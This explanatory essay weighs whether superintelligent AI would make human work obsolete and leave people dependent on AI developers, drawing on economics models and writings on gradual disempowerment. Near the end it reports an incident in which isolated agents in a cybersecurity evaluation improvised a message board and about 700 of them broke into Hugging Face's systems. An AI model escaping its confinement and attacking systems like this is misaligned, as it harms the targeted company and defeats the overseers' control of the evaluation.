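# Would superintelligent AI make human production obsolete and leave people dependent on AI developers?

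## What the claim says, step by step

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to human work if companies built it, and about who would then have power over whom. One argument is that if AI makes better information and better goods than people can, people will stop producing and will have to get what they need from AI. Power over them would then belong to the AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train and own the leading models.

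In full, the argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes better than people at producing information and products.
2. Human production stops being worth paying for.
3. People must then get both information and products from AI.
4. A few developers own that AI, and can refuse access to it or set its price.
5. People therefore depend on those developers.

Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, comes close to asserting the whole chain. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* describes a future in which the leading AI companies control much of the world's cognitive labour force and can harm a firm, or a whole country, by denying it access. He calls this a tail risk and says in a footnote that the concentration of power depends on how easily and cheaply rivals could catch up with the best models.

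The footnote points to a general weakness. None of the steps follows from the one before, though they read as if each did. A machine can outperform a translator without her losing her job, and if she does lose it, she may still have a dozen suppliers to buy from. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* (2026), by the economics writer Noah Smith, also separates the two problems, listing job loss and human obsolescence as one worry and the dominance of a few giant companies as another.

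### Superintelligence and AGI

The idea behind step 1 predates all of these companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was docile and explained to them how they could control it. People who repeat the line often drop this condition, though Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* reprints it.

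Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. People still disagree about whether the explosion is near. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, contrasts two positions. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps 80%.

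Economists have since put Good's idea into equations. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that has gone on for at least two hundred years. In their model, output comes from many tasks, and each task that engineers automate passes from labour to capital. They then treat research in the same way. Once machines perform every research task, the stock of ideas A grows at the rate

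dA/dt = K × A^φ,

where K is capital and φ measures how far existing ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is above zero, income becomes infinite in finite time, at least on paper. The three economists give several reasons for doubt, and one of them bears directly on step 1. Where tasks complement each other, output depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Computing speeds have risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have made modest gains and run up against the laws of thermodynamics. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, continue this line of work and argue that such weak links would tame the explosion.

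So Good's remark covers inventing, but it does not settle who would make physical goods. The usual definitions of superintelligence have the same limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a higher bar, a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They stress that even this system would not be omnipotent, and they leave forecasts about robots out of their study. Step 1 covers products as well as information, so it also needs the premise that someone will have the machinery, materials and energy to turn superior designs into superior goods.

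Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI closer to human ability than superintelligence is, and each company promotes its own definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft defines it as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. Under any of these definitions, the comparison could be with the best human, an average one or one picked at random.

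Another problem with OpenAI's wording is that economic value is not a cognitive property. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues, defining AGI by its market effect mixes a claim about capability with the economics of deployment. Anyone who adopts such a definition partly assumes step 2 in stating step 1. By contrast, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated individual and states that it does not directly predict automation.

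The most useful definition of AGI for questions about work comes from *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025). In his definition, AGI is AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough compute (computing power). This includes physical work, because he assumes computers can control the necessary machines, and social tasks such as therapy, because he assumes enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. The definition leaves open whether anyone would find it worthwhile to have machines do all this work.

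### Three meanings of "obsolete"

If AI does become better at everything, people might call human production obsolete because it is worse than machine production, because it is more expensive, or because nobody does it any more. These are different conditions, and step 1 establishes only the first.

Buyers often accept lower quality for a lower price. In Restrepo's model, a machine is cheaper than a person only if α × p is less than w, where α is the compute the machine needs to replicate an hour of the person's work, p is the price of a unit of compute, and w is the person's hourly wage. AGI guarantees only that α is finite. If a machine needs 40 units of compute to replace an hour of bookkeeping and each unit costs $1, a bookkeeper who charges $25 an hour keeps the work, however much better the machine is.

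She may not keep it for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, her rival's $40 becomes $2.50 in two years. But more valuable uses might bid up the price of compute, which is where comparative advantage (the principle that a producer does best by making what it gives up least to make) enters the dispute. Either way, step 2 needs the premise that no wage a person would accept is low enough to win the customer. That premise is about cost, and facts about ability can't establish it.

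A simulation by Aghion and colleagues suggests that this would take more automation than one might think. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the automated share approaches 100%, yet labour still receives around two-thirds of national income. This is because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive, so spending shifts towards them. But the result requires that some such tasks always remain, and AGI as Restrepo defines it removes that guarantee.

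People can also keep doing an activity after it loses its market or its prestige. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Lee later retired. People still play Go, and Carvalho notes that they have learned a lot from the machine's moves. Unpaid production of this kind matters more for food or nursing than for board games, because a household that can still grow vegetables, even slowly and badly, has something to fall back on.

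Genewein and colleagues consider a stricter test of obsolescence, under which a system working alone would do almost as well as the same system working with a large group of people. They chose not to base their definition on it, partly because readers could easily overlook that people would still have to use the system to get results they find worthwhile. That is true, but it offers little reassurance to workers such as bookkeepers, because knowing what one wants is a customer's role and customers are not usually paid for it.

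### Published results and daily supplies

Even if nobody could sell their work, step 3 would not follow for everything people use, because AI would need to produce some of those things only once.

Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. Jones (2007), in *Growth and Ideas*, separates objects, such as oil, pencils and jet planes, from ideas, which are instructions or recipes. Ideas are non-rival and objects are not. VoxEU's *New ideas about new ideas* describes oral rehydration therapy as a favourite example of Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for work on this subject. Dissolving a few minerals, salts and a little sugar in water in the right proportions makes a drink that saves children who would otherwise die of dehydration. The recipe does not become scarcer as more parents use it.

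A mathematical proof works the same way. If a developer's AI proves a theorem and the developer publishes the proof, any mathematician can check it, teach it and build on it, even if the developer later shuts down.

People who need a daily supply of answers remain dependent on whoever provides it. Each answer is information, but a new question needs a new answer, and the compute that produces it is an object that cannot serve another customer at the same time. Medicines are an intermediate case. The formula is an idea, and once it is published, anyone with a suitable factory can make the medicine. But a patient still needs a pill every day, and if only AI-run plants can make it, publishing the formula does not help her much. Similarly, in Jones's other example, the recipe for turning sand into computer chips is of little use to someone who has only sand.

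A non-rival good can serve everyone, but its owner may keep it secret. Aghion and colleagues conjecture that AI could make copying so quick that inventors would rely on trade secrets instead of patents, which disclose the invention. Step 3 therefore needs two premises of its own. First, the things people want from AI must be things that somebody has to keep supplying or that the owner keeps secret. Second, people must be unable either to make these things themselves or to do without them.

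### Ownership and dependence

People could need AI without needing a particular company's AI. A trained model is information that a computer can copy without loss, so a developer's control over it depends on secrecy and law. Step 4 assumes that both will last and that few others will build anything as good. Genewein and colleagues expect roughly the reverse for today's abilities. They think that as costs fall, automated cognitive work will become a commodity and its suppliers interchangeable, except where the buyer needs the very best model, as in cyber-defence. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* raises a more basic doubt about whether AI with such fantastic capabilities would remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. If that doubt is right, Good's condition that the machine be docile is also a condition for anyone to own it.

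The last step is from ownership to dependence. In the classic sociological account, Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), one party depends on another more the more it wants what the other provides, and less the more easily it can get that elsewhere. In Emerson's example, a home builder who needs a loan depends on the lender in proportion to his desire for the house, and less if other lenders have money to offer. Emerson equated one party's power with the other's dependence on it, so the lender's power over the builder equals the builder's dependence on the lender.

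A buyer's dependence on an AI supplier can be measured by the cost of losing that supplier. For example, two clinics might each pay the same developer $20,000 a month for a diagnostic service worth $100,000 a month to them, leaving each $80,000 ahead. The city clinic could switch to a rival model worth $95,000 at the same price, so losing its supplier would cost it $5,000 a month, plus the trouble of switching. The island clinic is in a country whose regulator has licensed only one model. Its next best option is to fly in doctors, whose work is worth $60,000 a month and costs $55,000, so losing its supplier would cost it $75,000 a month.

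The AI outperforms the doctors by the same margin in both places, and both clinics pay the same amount, but only the island clinic depends on the developer. The developer could raise the price by almost $75,000 a month before that clinic would be better off leaving, whereas the city clinic would go elsewhere after a rise of little more than $5,000. Human work matters here even when it is worse and more expensive than the AI's, because it is the fallback. If the island had kept its own doctors at $30,000 a month, losing the service would cost the clinic $50,000 instead of $75,000.

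Emerson added that such power exists whether or not anyone uses it, so customers can be dependent on a developer that never refuses them service. He also insisted that dependence runs both ways. A developer with many thousands of clients can easily lose one clinic but not all of them, which gives clinics a reason to bargain together. Having only a few owners is therefore not enough to establish step 5. Two developers selling nearly identical services may have less power over their customers than a single mediocre developer with no competitor.

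### Four views

People who accept that AI may far surpass human ability still part ways over these premises, and four views have formed.

The first view is that every step holds, so people would depend on a few developers for intelligence, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of selling on a meter. The second is that people would keep producing for pay even if machines were better at everything, because compute would have more valuable uses than replacing them. The third, which *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) represents among lawyers, is that competition would make AI cheap and any one supplier replaceable. People who hold the fourth view agree that somebody would have the power, but expect it to be governments or the owners of scarce inputs such as chips, energy and land.

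## The case that people would depend on AI developers

On 11 March 2026, Sam Altman told BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington that he foresees intelligence as a utility, like electricity or water, which people buy "from us on a meter". According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he had just explained that OpenAI and every other model provider would make their money by selling tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. A customer could buy a few cheap tokens from a small model or spend millions of dollars, someday billions, to have a model work on one valuable problem.

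Minutes earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", an old energy industry slogan that he admitted didn't quite work. This is compatible with selling AI on a meter, because he expects to bill by use and hopes the price will be low if companies build enough data centres. If they build too few, he said, either OpenAI will have nothing left to sell or the price will rise until AI goes mostly to the rich, unless society rations it by central planning, which he thinks almost always goes badly. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* took the word "utility" as a tacit admission that governments would have to subsidise the industry. Altman's own explanation was that he wants AI to be so abundant that future generations expect it everywhere and don't think about it.

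He also expects that the head of a large company, the president of a major country or a Nobel-winning scientist will eventually be unable to do the job without heavy use of AI. At the same event, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, Altman said capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people in many jobs find it hard to "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI. He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it.

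### When revenue no longer comes from people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) consider what would happen if that balance disappeared. They start from the premise that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting.

Suppose a government can spend $100 million on technical colleges. If the graduates would later pay an extra $150 million in tax, even a selfish ruler would build the colleges. But if AI does the graduates' jobs for less than they could live on, they would pay no extra tax, and the same ruler would do better to spend the money on power stations for data centres.

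Companies make a similar calculation about their staff. Silicon Valley firms offer engineers high salaries, free meals and a laundry service because they need engineers and have to compete for them. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms would begin by hiring fewer juniors. As the systems improved, firms would lay off more senior staff too, and those that refused would lose to competitors that went ahead.

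Companies would then earn revenue by using AI, states by taxing those companies, and developers by selling AI to both. Drago and Laine call the developers the new rentiers because they would live by charging everyone else for access to AI. The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies.

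Drago and Laine accept that parents will always want human teachers, but argue that somebody also has to fund the schools. Parents without wages couldn't, and a state that gains nothing from educated citizens would have little reason to. Drago and Laine also don't think companies would need ordinary customers for long, because companies could sell to one another and to the owners of capital, who may want to colonise Mars or stay in power.

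### How far the oil comparison holds

Like oil, AI takes immense capital to produce, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and it could bring in revenue whether or not the local population is healthy or educated. Drago and Laine think AI would in some ways be worse than oil. An oil state has to plan for the day its oil runs out or loses its buyers, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries. A state that depends on AI revenue would have no such reason to diversify. An oil state also needs people as soldiers and officials, but AI and robots might take over those jobs.

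The evidence for a "resource curse" in oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource revenue per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

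Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's are generous because they fear revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have much less to fear. They may be right, but their claim depends on AI's use in policing and warfare, and a state could live on AI revenue for years before it had an army that never refuses an order.

Norway fits Drago and Laine's argument less well. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and the public has shared in the wealth. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Many of the countries that would tax AI companies are already democracies, so Equatorial Guinea may be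 a poor guide to what would happen in them. Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well governed as Norway, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

The comparison between AI and oil is weakest on price. Oil earns its owners large profits because cheap deposits are few and nobody can copy them. A trained model is a file that can be copied, and Drago and Laine themselves expect that anyone with enough money for chips will be able to run a copy of a star researcher, which would drive down the price of talent. If several developers sell such copies, competition could leave them with modest profits. The state would still depend less on taxing workers, because cheap AI replaces them at least as readily as expensive AI does, and the government could tax whoever ended up with the profits, perhaps landlords or energy companies.

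Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their revenue to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the companies that make and use AI came to supply shares as large as oil's while income taxes shrank, governments would be losing their financial reason to invest in workers.

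Their answer has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. They want defences against AI-enabled catastrophes, partly because these dangers give governments a reason to centralise control of AI. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and later AI that serves individual users, so that everyone controls some of the AI economy. They also want institutions to be more accountable to ordinary people. Drago has gone into this line of work himself. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) introduces him as a co-founder of Workshop Labs and discusses its privacy-preserving approach.

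The plan to augment workers is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. In Drago and Laine's account of the firm, the best systems eventually do better work without human interruption, so tools that keep a person involved would lose to tools that don't. Giving people control of AI avoids this problem, but they would then live off their assets rather than their work, and somebody would have to ensure that they own enough.

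### Losing control without a takeover

In Drago and Laine's account, powerful people pursue their own interests at everyone else's expense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any human or machine trying to take it.

People steer institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because no economy, culture or state has ever been able to run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider this unintended influence more important, and say it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

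People are both workers and customers. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because someone wants her work. If AI does the work, by default she stops earning wages, and businesses have less reason to make what she wants.

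Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version. In the mild one, people live well on dividends or a basic income while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions about what to build. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some necessities become unaffordable, even though entertainment and advice cost almost nothing.

They also argue that AI could weaken a rough limit on how harmful a successful ideology can be. Ideas used to spread from person to person, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even while its human followers suffered.

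The evidence here is thin. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models adopt the character. This shows that machines can easily copy a cultural pattern, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that it did little harm.

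States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a cruel rule leniently. A government funded by AI profits and staffed by automated police and officials could ignore its citizens much more easily, and its laws might become too complex for them to follow without AI help. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems what to propose, how to draft it and what the existing law means.

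Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. A company that profits from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising to promote rules and attitudes that let it replace more. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone a basic income, people can still buy goods, but they now live on money from a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens, reversing the earlier relationship.

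### Whether people would notice and stop it

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might be unable to stop this even if it happened over years, in public, where they could presumably see it and object. A country might grow richer throughout, which would hide the shift in power. People who did see the danger would try to use the state to protect their jobs, or public opinion to restrain the state, while AI companies were using their money to influence both. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind others, so the most powerful economies might be those where people have the least say. Companies would also have more to gain from evading rules that cost them more to follow.

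These replies show that people could notice the problem and still fail to stop it, but they don't show that people would fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the historical example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Many governments eventually banned tobacco advertising and smoking in public places. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the voters and officials who secured those bans still had the economic power that AI would remove. If so, people would have to act while governments and companies still needed them. The paper takes a similar position. It says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, but that people can still intervene, for example by taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how much influence people have left.

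*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. If progress stopped while firms and armies still needed many people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

### Companies that lose what they know

A company can also come to depend on AI developers by teaching its trade to their models. In an essay posted on X on 14 June 2026, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, warned of a world in which every company gives up value to "a few models that eat everything they see". The essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*.

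Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella worries that AI suppliers could absorb the professional knowledge of the companies that use their models. An insurer, for instance, may have spent forty years learning which claims are suspicious. If its AI supplier's models absorb that judgement, the supplier can sell it to every other insurer, and the first insurer ends up renting a skill that used to set it apart, at the same price as its competitors. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* quotes him as saying that whole industries could find their knowledge "commoditized right out from underneath them". He proposes that companies build their own learning systems on top of whichever model they use. His test is whether a company can replace the underlying model without losing what it has taught the system.

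Nadella has an interest in this advice, because Microsoft sells the cloud services and tools that companies would use to build such systems, and The Decoder notes that Microsoft's own models lag behind the competition. Microsoft is also the biggest financial backer of OpenAI, which is the kind of company he is warning about. His change of mind is perhaps more telling. In March 2025 he said that models were becoming commodities and that the value lay in the products around them. The Decoder's explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic may have models that other companies can't easily match.

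It is less clear how the knowledge would leave the insurer. The major AI vendors promise in their standard business contracts not to train on customers' data by default. A vendor could still learn a good deal by sending its engineers to work inside a customer's business, though what it may keep depends on the contract.

Nadella is more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues that resistance would succeed. He writes that if a few models took all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". That assumes the hollowed-out industries, their workers and voters would still have enough power to refuse, which *Gradual Disempowerment* questions.

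### Whether the argument needs a dominant developer

Of these writers, Nadella relies most on a shortage of good suppliers. His warning requires a few models to be so much better than the rest that a company has to use them even while they absorb its expertise. It could hold even if human work in general kept its value. If a dozen models were about equally good, the insurer could choose a supplier that promised not to learn from it. Carvalho's scenario, in which a developer cuts off a whole country, also depends on good suppliers being scarce.

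Although Altman spoke of people buying metered AI "from us", he expected other providers to sell tokens too. He told the same audience that the science behind AI would become so widely known that its principles would fit on a T-shirt. He thought lasting advantages would come from things like infrastructure, industrial know-how and how well a model fits into a customer's work. If he is right, people could need AI as much as they need electricity and still be free to change supplier, unless only one or two companies could afford the data centres.

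Drago and Laine expect there to be several powerful actors and doubt that one developer will take over the world. Their claim that AI companies would collect rents from the whole economy depends on there being few developers. But they argue that states would stop investing in people, however many developers there were, if human work lost its value and someone other than workers paid the taxes.

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even with hundreds of AI developers, and they say that much of the power might pass to AI systems rather than to any small group of people. The heads of AI companies could then lose control along with everyone else. This supports the claim that people would become dependent, but not that they would depend on developers. Splitting the largest AI companies into twenty competing firms would remove most of Nadella's worry, but it could speed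 up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because in their account competition pushes firms and governments to replace people.

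## The case that people would go on producing

Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect firms and governments to stop paying people once AI does their work better and more cheaply. The oldest objection, from trade theory, is that a producer who is worse at everything can still find customers because the better producer can't do everything at once.

### Reports and meals

Suppose an hour of compute can produce either 100 reports or 50 meals, and an hour of human work can produce either 1 report or 2 meals. The machine has an absolute advantage in both because it makes more of each in an hour. But it gives up 2 reports for every meal it makes, while a person gives up only half a report. This opportunity cost is lower for the person, so she has a comparative advantage in cooking.

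If she trades meals for reports one for one, she can cook 2 meals in an hour and swap them for 2 reports, twice as many as she could have written in that time. The machine's owner gets 2 meals for 2 reports, when using the machine to make them would have meant producing 4 fewer reports. Any rate between half a report and 2 reports per meal leaves both better off. This is true however large the machine's lead is. If the machine could produce 100,000 reports or 50,000 meals in an hour, each meal it made would still mean 2 fewer reports.

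Who gets most of the gain depends on who owns the compute. A company that owned all of it could offer the cook barely more than half a report per meal, leaving her hardly better off than if she worked alone. Several owners competing for her meals would raise their offers towards 2 reports per meal. People could therefore go on producing and still have reason to worry about a dominant developer.

The argument requires compute to be scarce enough that every hour of it has a more valuable use than replacing the cook. If the owner still had idle machines after making every report that anyone wanted, the owner could use them to cook without giving up any reports, and nobody would need the cook.

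Even then, she may earn very little. The machine can cook as many meals in a twenty-fifth of an hour as she cooks in an hour (2), so customers won't pay her more per hour than a twenty-fifth of what an hour of compute costs. If compute costs $500 an hour, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If it costs $50, she can earn at most $2, which may not cover her rent. Restrepo's model has the same kind of ceiling on wages. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that comparative advantage implies some human labour will stay valuable, but implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

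### Smith's argument and the limits he admits

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied the principle to a world in which AI is better than people at every task. In his example, a given amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200. Using the compute for the appointment would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor keeps her patients even though the AI is five times better.

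The conclusion holds less reliably in this example than in the one about the cook. A slow cook can charge the same per meal as a fast one and earn less per hour, but a patient can't combine five poor appointments into one good one. He compares what each appointment is worth to him with what it costs. If the compute costs $900, the AI leaves him $100 better off, so the doctor can charge up to $100. If the compute costs less than $800, he will choose the AI even if the doctor works for nothing.

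Readers told Smith that compute would become far too cheap for his argument to work. Smith replied that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that cheaper AI makes society richer, that a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best, and that this spending keeps the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else high. He may be right, but this is a prediction about demand and doesn't follow from comparative advantage. The doctor keeps her job only if people keep finding valuable engineering for each new data centre to do. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in conditions very different from those it was meant for.

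When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added a preface complaining that most people had read it as a promise of plentiful, well-paid jobs. He had claimed only that such jobs were possible. They might exist, for example, if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use.

The limit has to be specific to AI, as the example of horses shows. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they also needed urban land for stables and people's time to look after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, that land and time were worth more in other uses, and the horse population collapsed. People and AI both need energy. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford fuel or food, comparative advantage won't protect them.

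Smith thinks this might not happen, because governments would probably intervene before people starved and because energy isn't the main constraint on compute. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. He still favours some legal limit on data centres in the 2026 preface. Such a limit would protect wages by keeping compute scarce, but it would also make existing compute more valuable to its owners.

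Smith also worries that a few owners of AI could become enormously rich while most people got a 10% raise, and that comparative advantage could shift faster than people can retrain. For example, he imagines AI taking over medicine and the work returning to people ten years later, after medical schools have declined. His last worry is that AI might come to own itself, and its profits would then no longer go to people.

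### Teams of people against copies of a model

Smith concedes that AI could be better at everything, but argues that people would still produce because AI would have more valuable things to do. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a reason why human work might be better than AI's for a while, even when the AI outperforms the average person. People have different strengths, so they can cover for each other's weaknesses, whereas copies of one model all have the same ones.

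Their example has fourteen people. Six are coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. Two are coordinators, who score 1 at both but help others work together. A firm needs both skills. To get its competence, the model takes the average coding score a and the average writing score b of its members and combines them as

2 / (1/a + 1/b),

which penalises a firm heavily for its weaker skill. A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5.

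An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would beat each of the fourteen people individually but fall short of the mixed team. Adding copies wouldn't raise its competence, because a hundred copies that score 3 still average 3. If the AI coordinated as well as the average person in the example, it would need to score about 4.7 at both tasks to match the team's output per head.

The best size for a firm depends on how well its workers coordinate. The specialists score 0.75 on coordination, so the best size for their firms is six. In a larger firm, meetings and misunderstandings take away more output than the extra workers add. Better coordination raises the best size, and above a score of 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size.

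Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI. A copy of an AI costs 1 unit to run, and a person who stays at home gets the equivalent of 0.25 units.

| AI in the example | Score at each task | Coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Matches the average person | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
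| Average at tasks, superb at coordination | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 13 |
| Better than everyone at everything | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Even an AI that only matches the average person cuts the specialists' pay by 30%, because firms can run as many copies as they like and the extra output lowers prices. Yet all twelve specialists keep working in every case. In the last case, they do so because they accept pay of 0.27, which is about a quarter of the cost of a copy and barely more than they would get by staying at home. Imas and colleagues add that this describes AI just past the threshold of superintelligence, and that they don't consider what happens to employment if AI improves further.

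The jobs are much less secure if people have something better to fall back on. When Imas and colleagues raise the value of staying at home to 1, the same as the cost of a copy, an AI that scores only 4 at each task can put all twelve specialists out of work. This happens suddenly, when its coordination score reaches about 0.85 and firms made up entirely of AI become cheaper than human ones. The AI is still less competent than a human team, but it works well in larger firms. In a version where people and AI work in the same firm, the specialists lose their jobs gradually as the AI's task scores rise from 3 to about 3.3.

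In the general model, human work disappears completely if the AI is better than every possible mix of people, both in each skill and in coordination, and if a copy costs no more than the lowest wage people would accept. Superintelligence as usually defined would presumably meet the first condition. So the variety of human ability could protect jobs until superintelligence arrives, but after that people would have to compete on price.

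The protection might end sooner, because the model allows only one type of AI at a time. If a developer can train one AI that excels at coding and another at writing, it can combine them just as a firm combines people. The human team's variety would then give it no advantage.

Imas and colleagues think that AI systems still coordinate poorly. They cite an estimate that doubling the number of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) raises output by only about 40% to 60%, though the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation improvised a message board, and 700 agents went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues consider this a failure of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned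 tasks. But if 700 agents can organise a break-in together, they may soon be able to organise ordinary work.

### Knowledge that people have on the spot

People also differ in what they know. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't easily put it into words or pass it on in time. A shopkeeper knows which surplus stock could fill a gap in supplies, and a haulier knows which lorry will come home half empty. Hayek wrote that such knowledge gives "practically every individual" an "advantage over all others", but that it is useful only if that person makes the decision or helps to make it. If he was right, a superintelligence in a distant data centre would still need people, because however well it reasoned, it would lack their local knowledge.

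Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model Hayek's argument and then examine how AI affects it. For example, the manager of a chain café can learn what her neighbourhood likes. If the chain owns the café, that knowledge is worth nothing to her once she falls out with head office. If she owns the café, she can use the knowledge either way, so she tries harder to acquire it and the business produces more. This favours local ownership as long as she can't transfer the knowledge to anyone else.

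AI can remove that condition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that machine learning systems can extract skills from recordings of experts at work, and that Walmart's headquarters can learn from till data what a local shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive. Head office can then own the knowledge together with the ovens, and it has the advantage of being able to coordinate all its cafés. With two managers, central ownership is sure to produce more if

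λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the factor by which joint control multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could achieve without head office. If she could achieve a fifth of it alone, joint control has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

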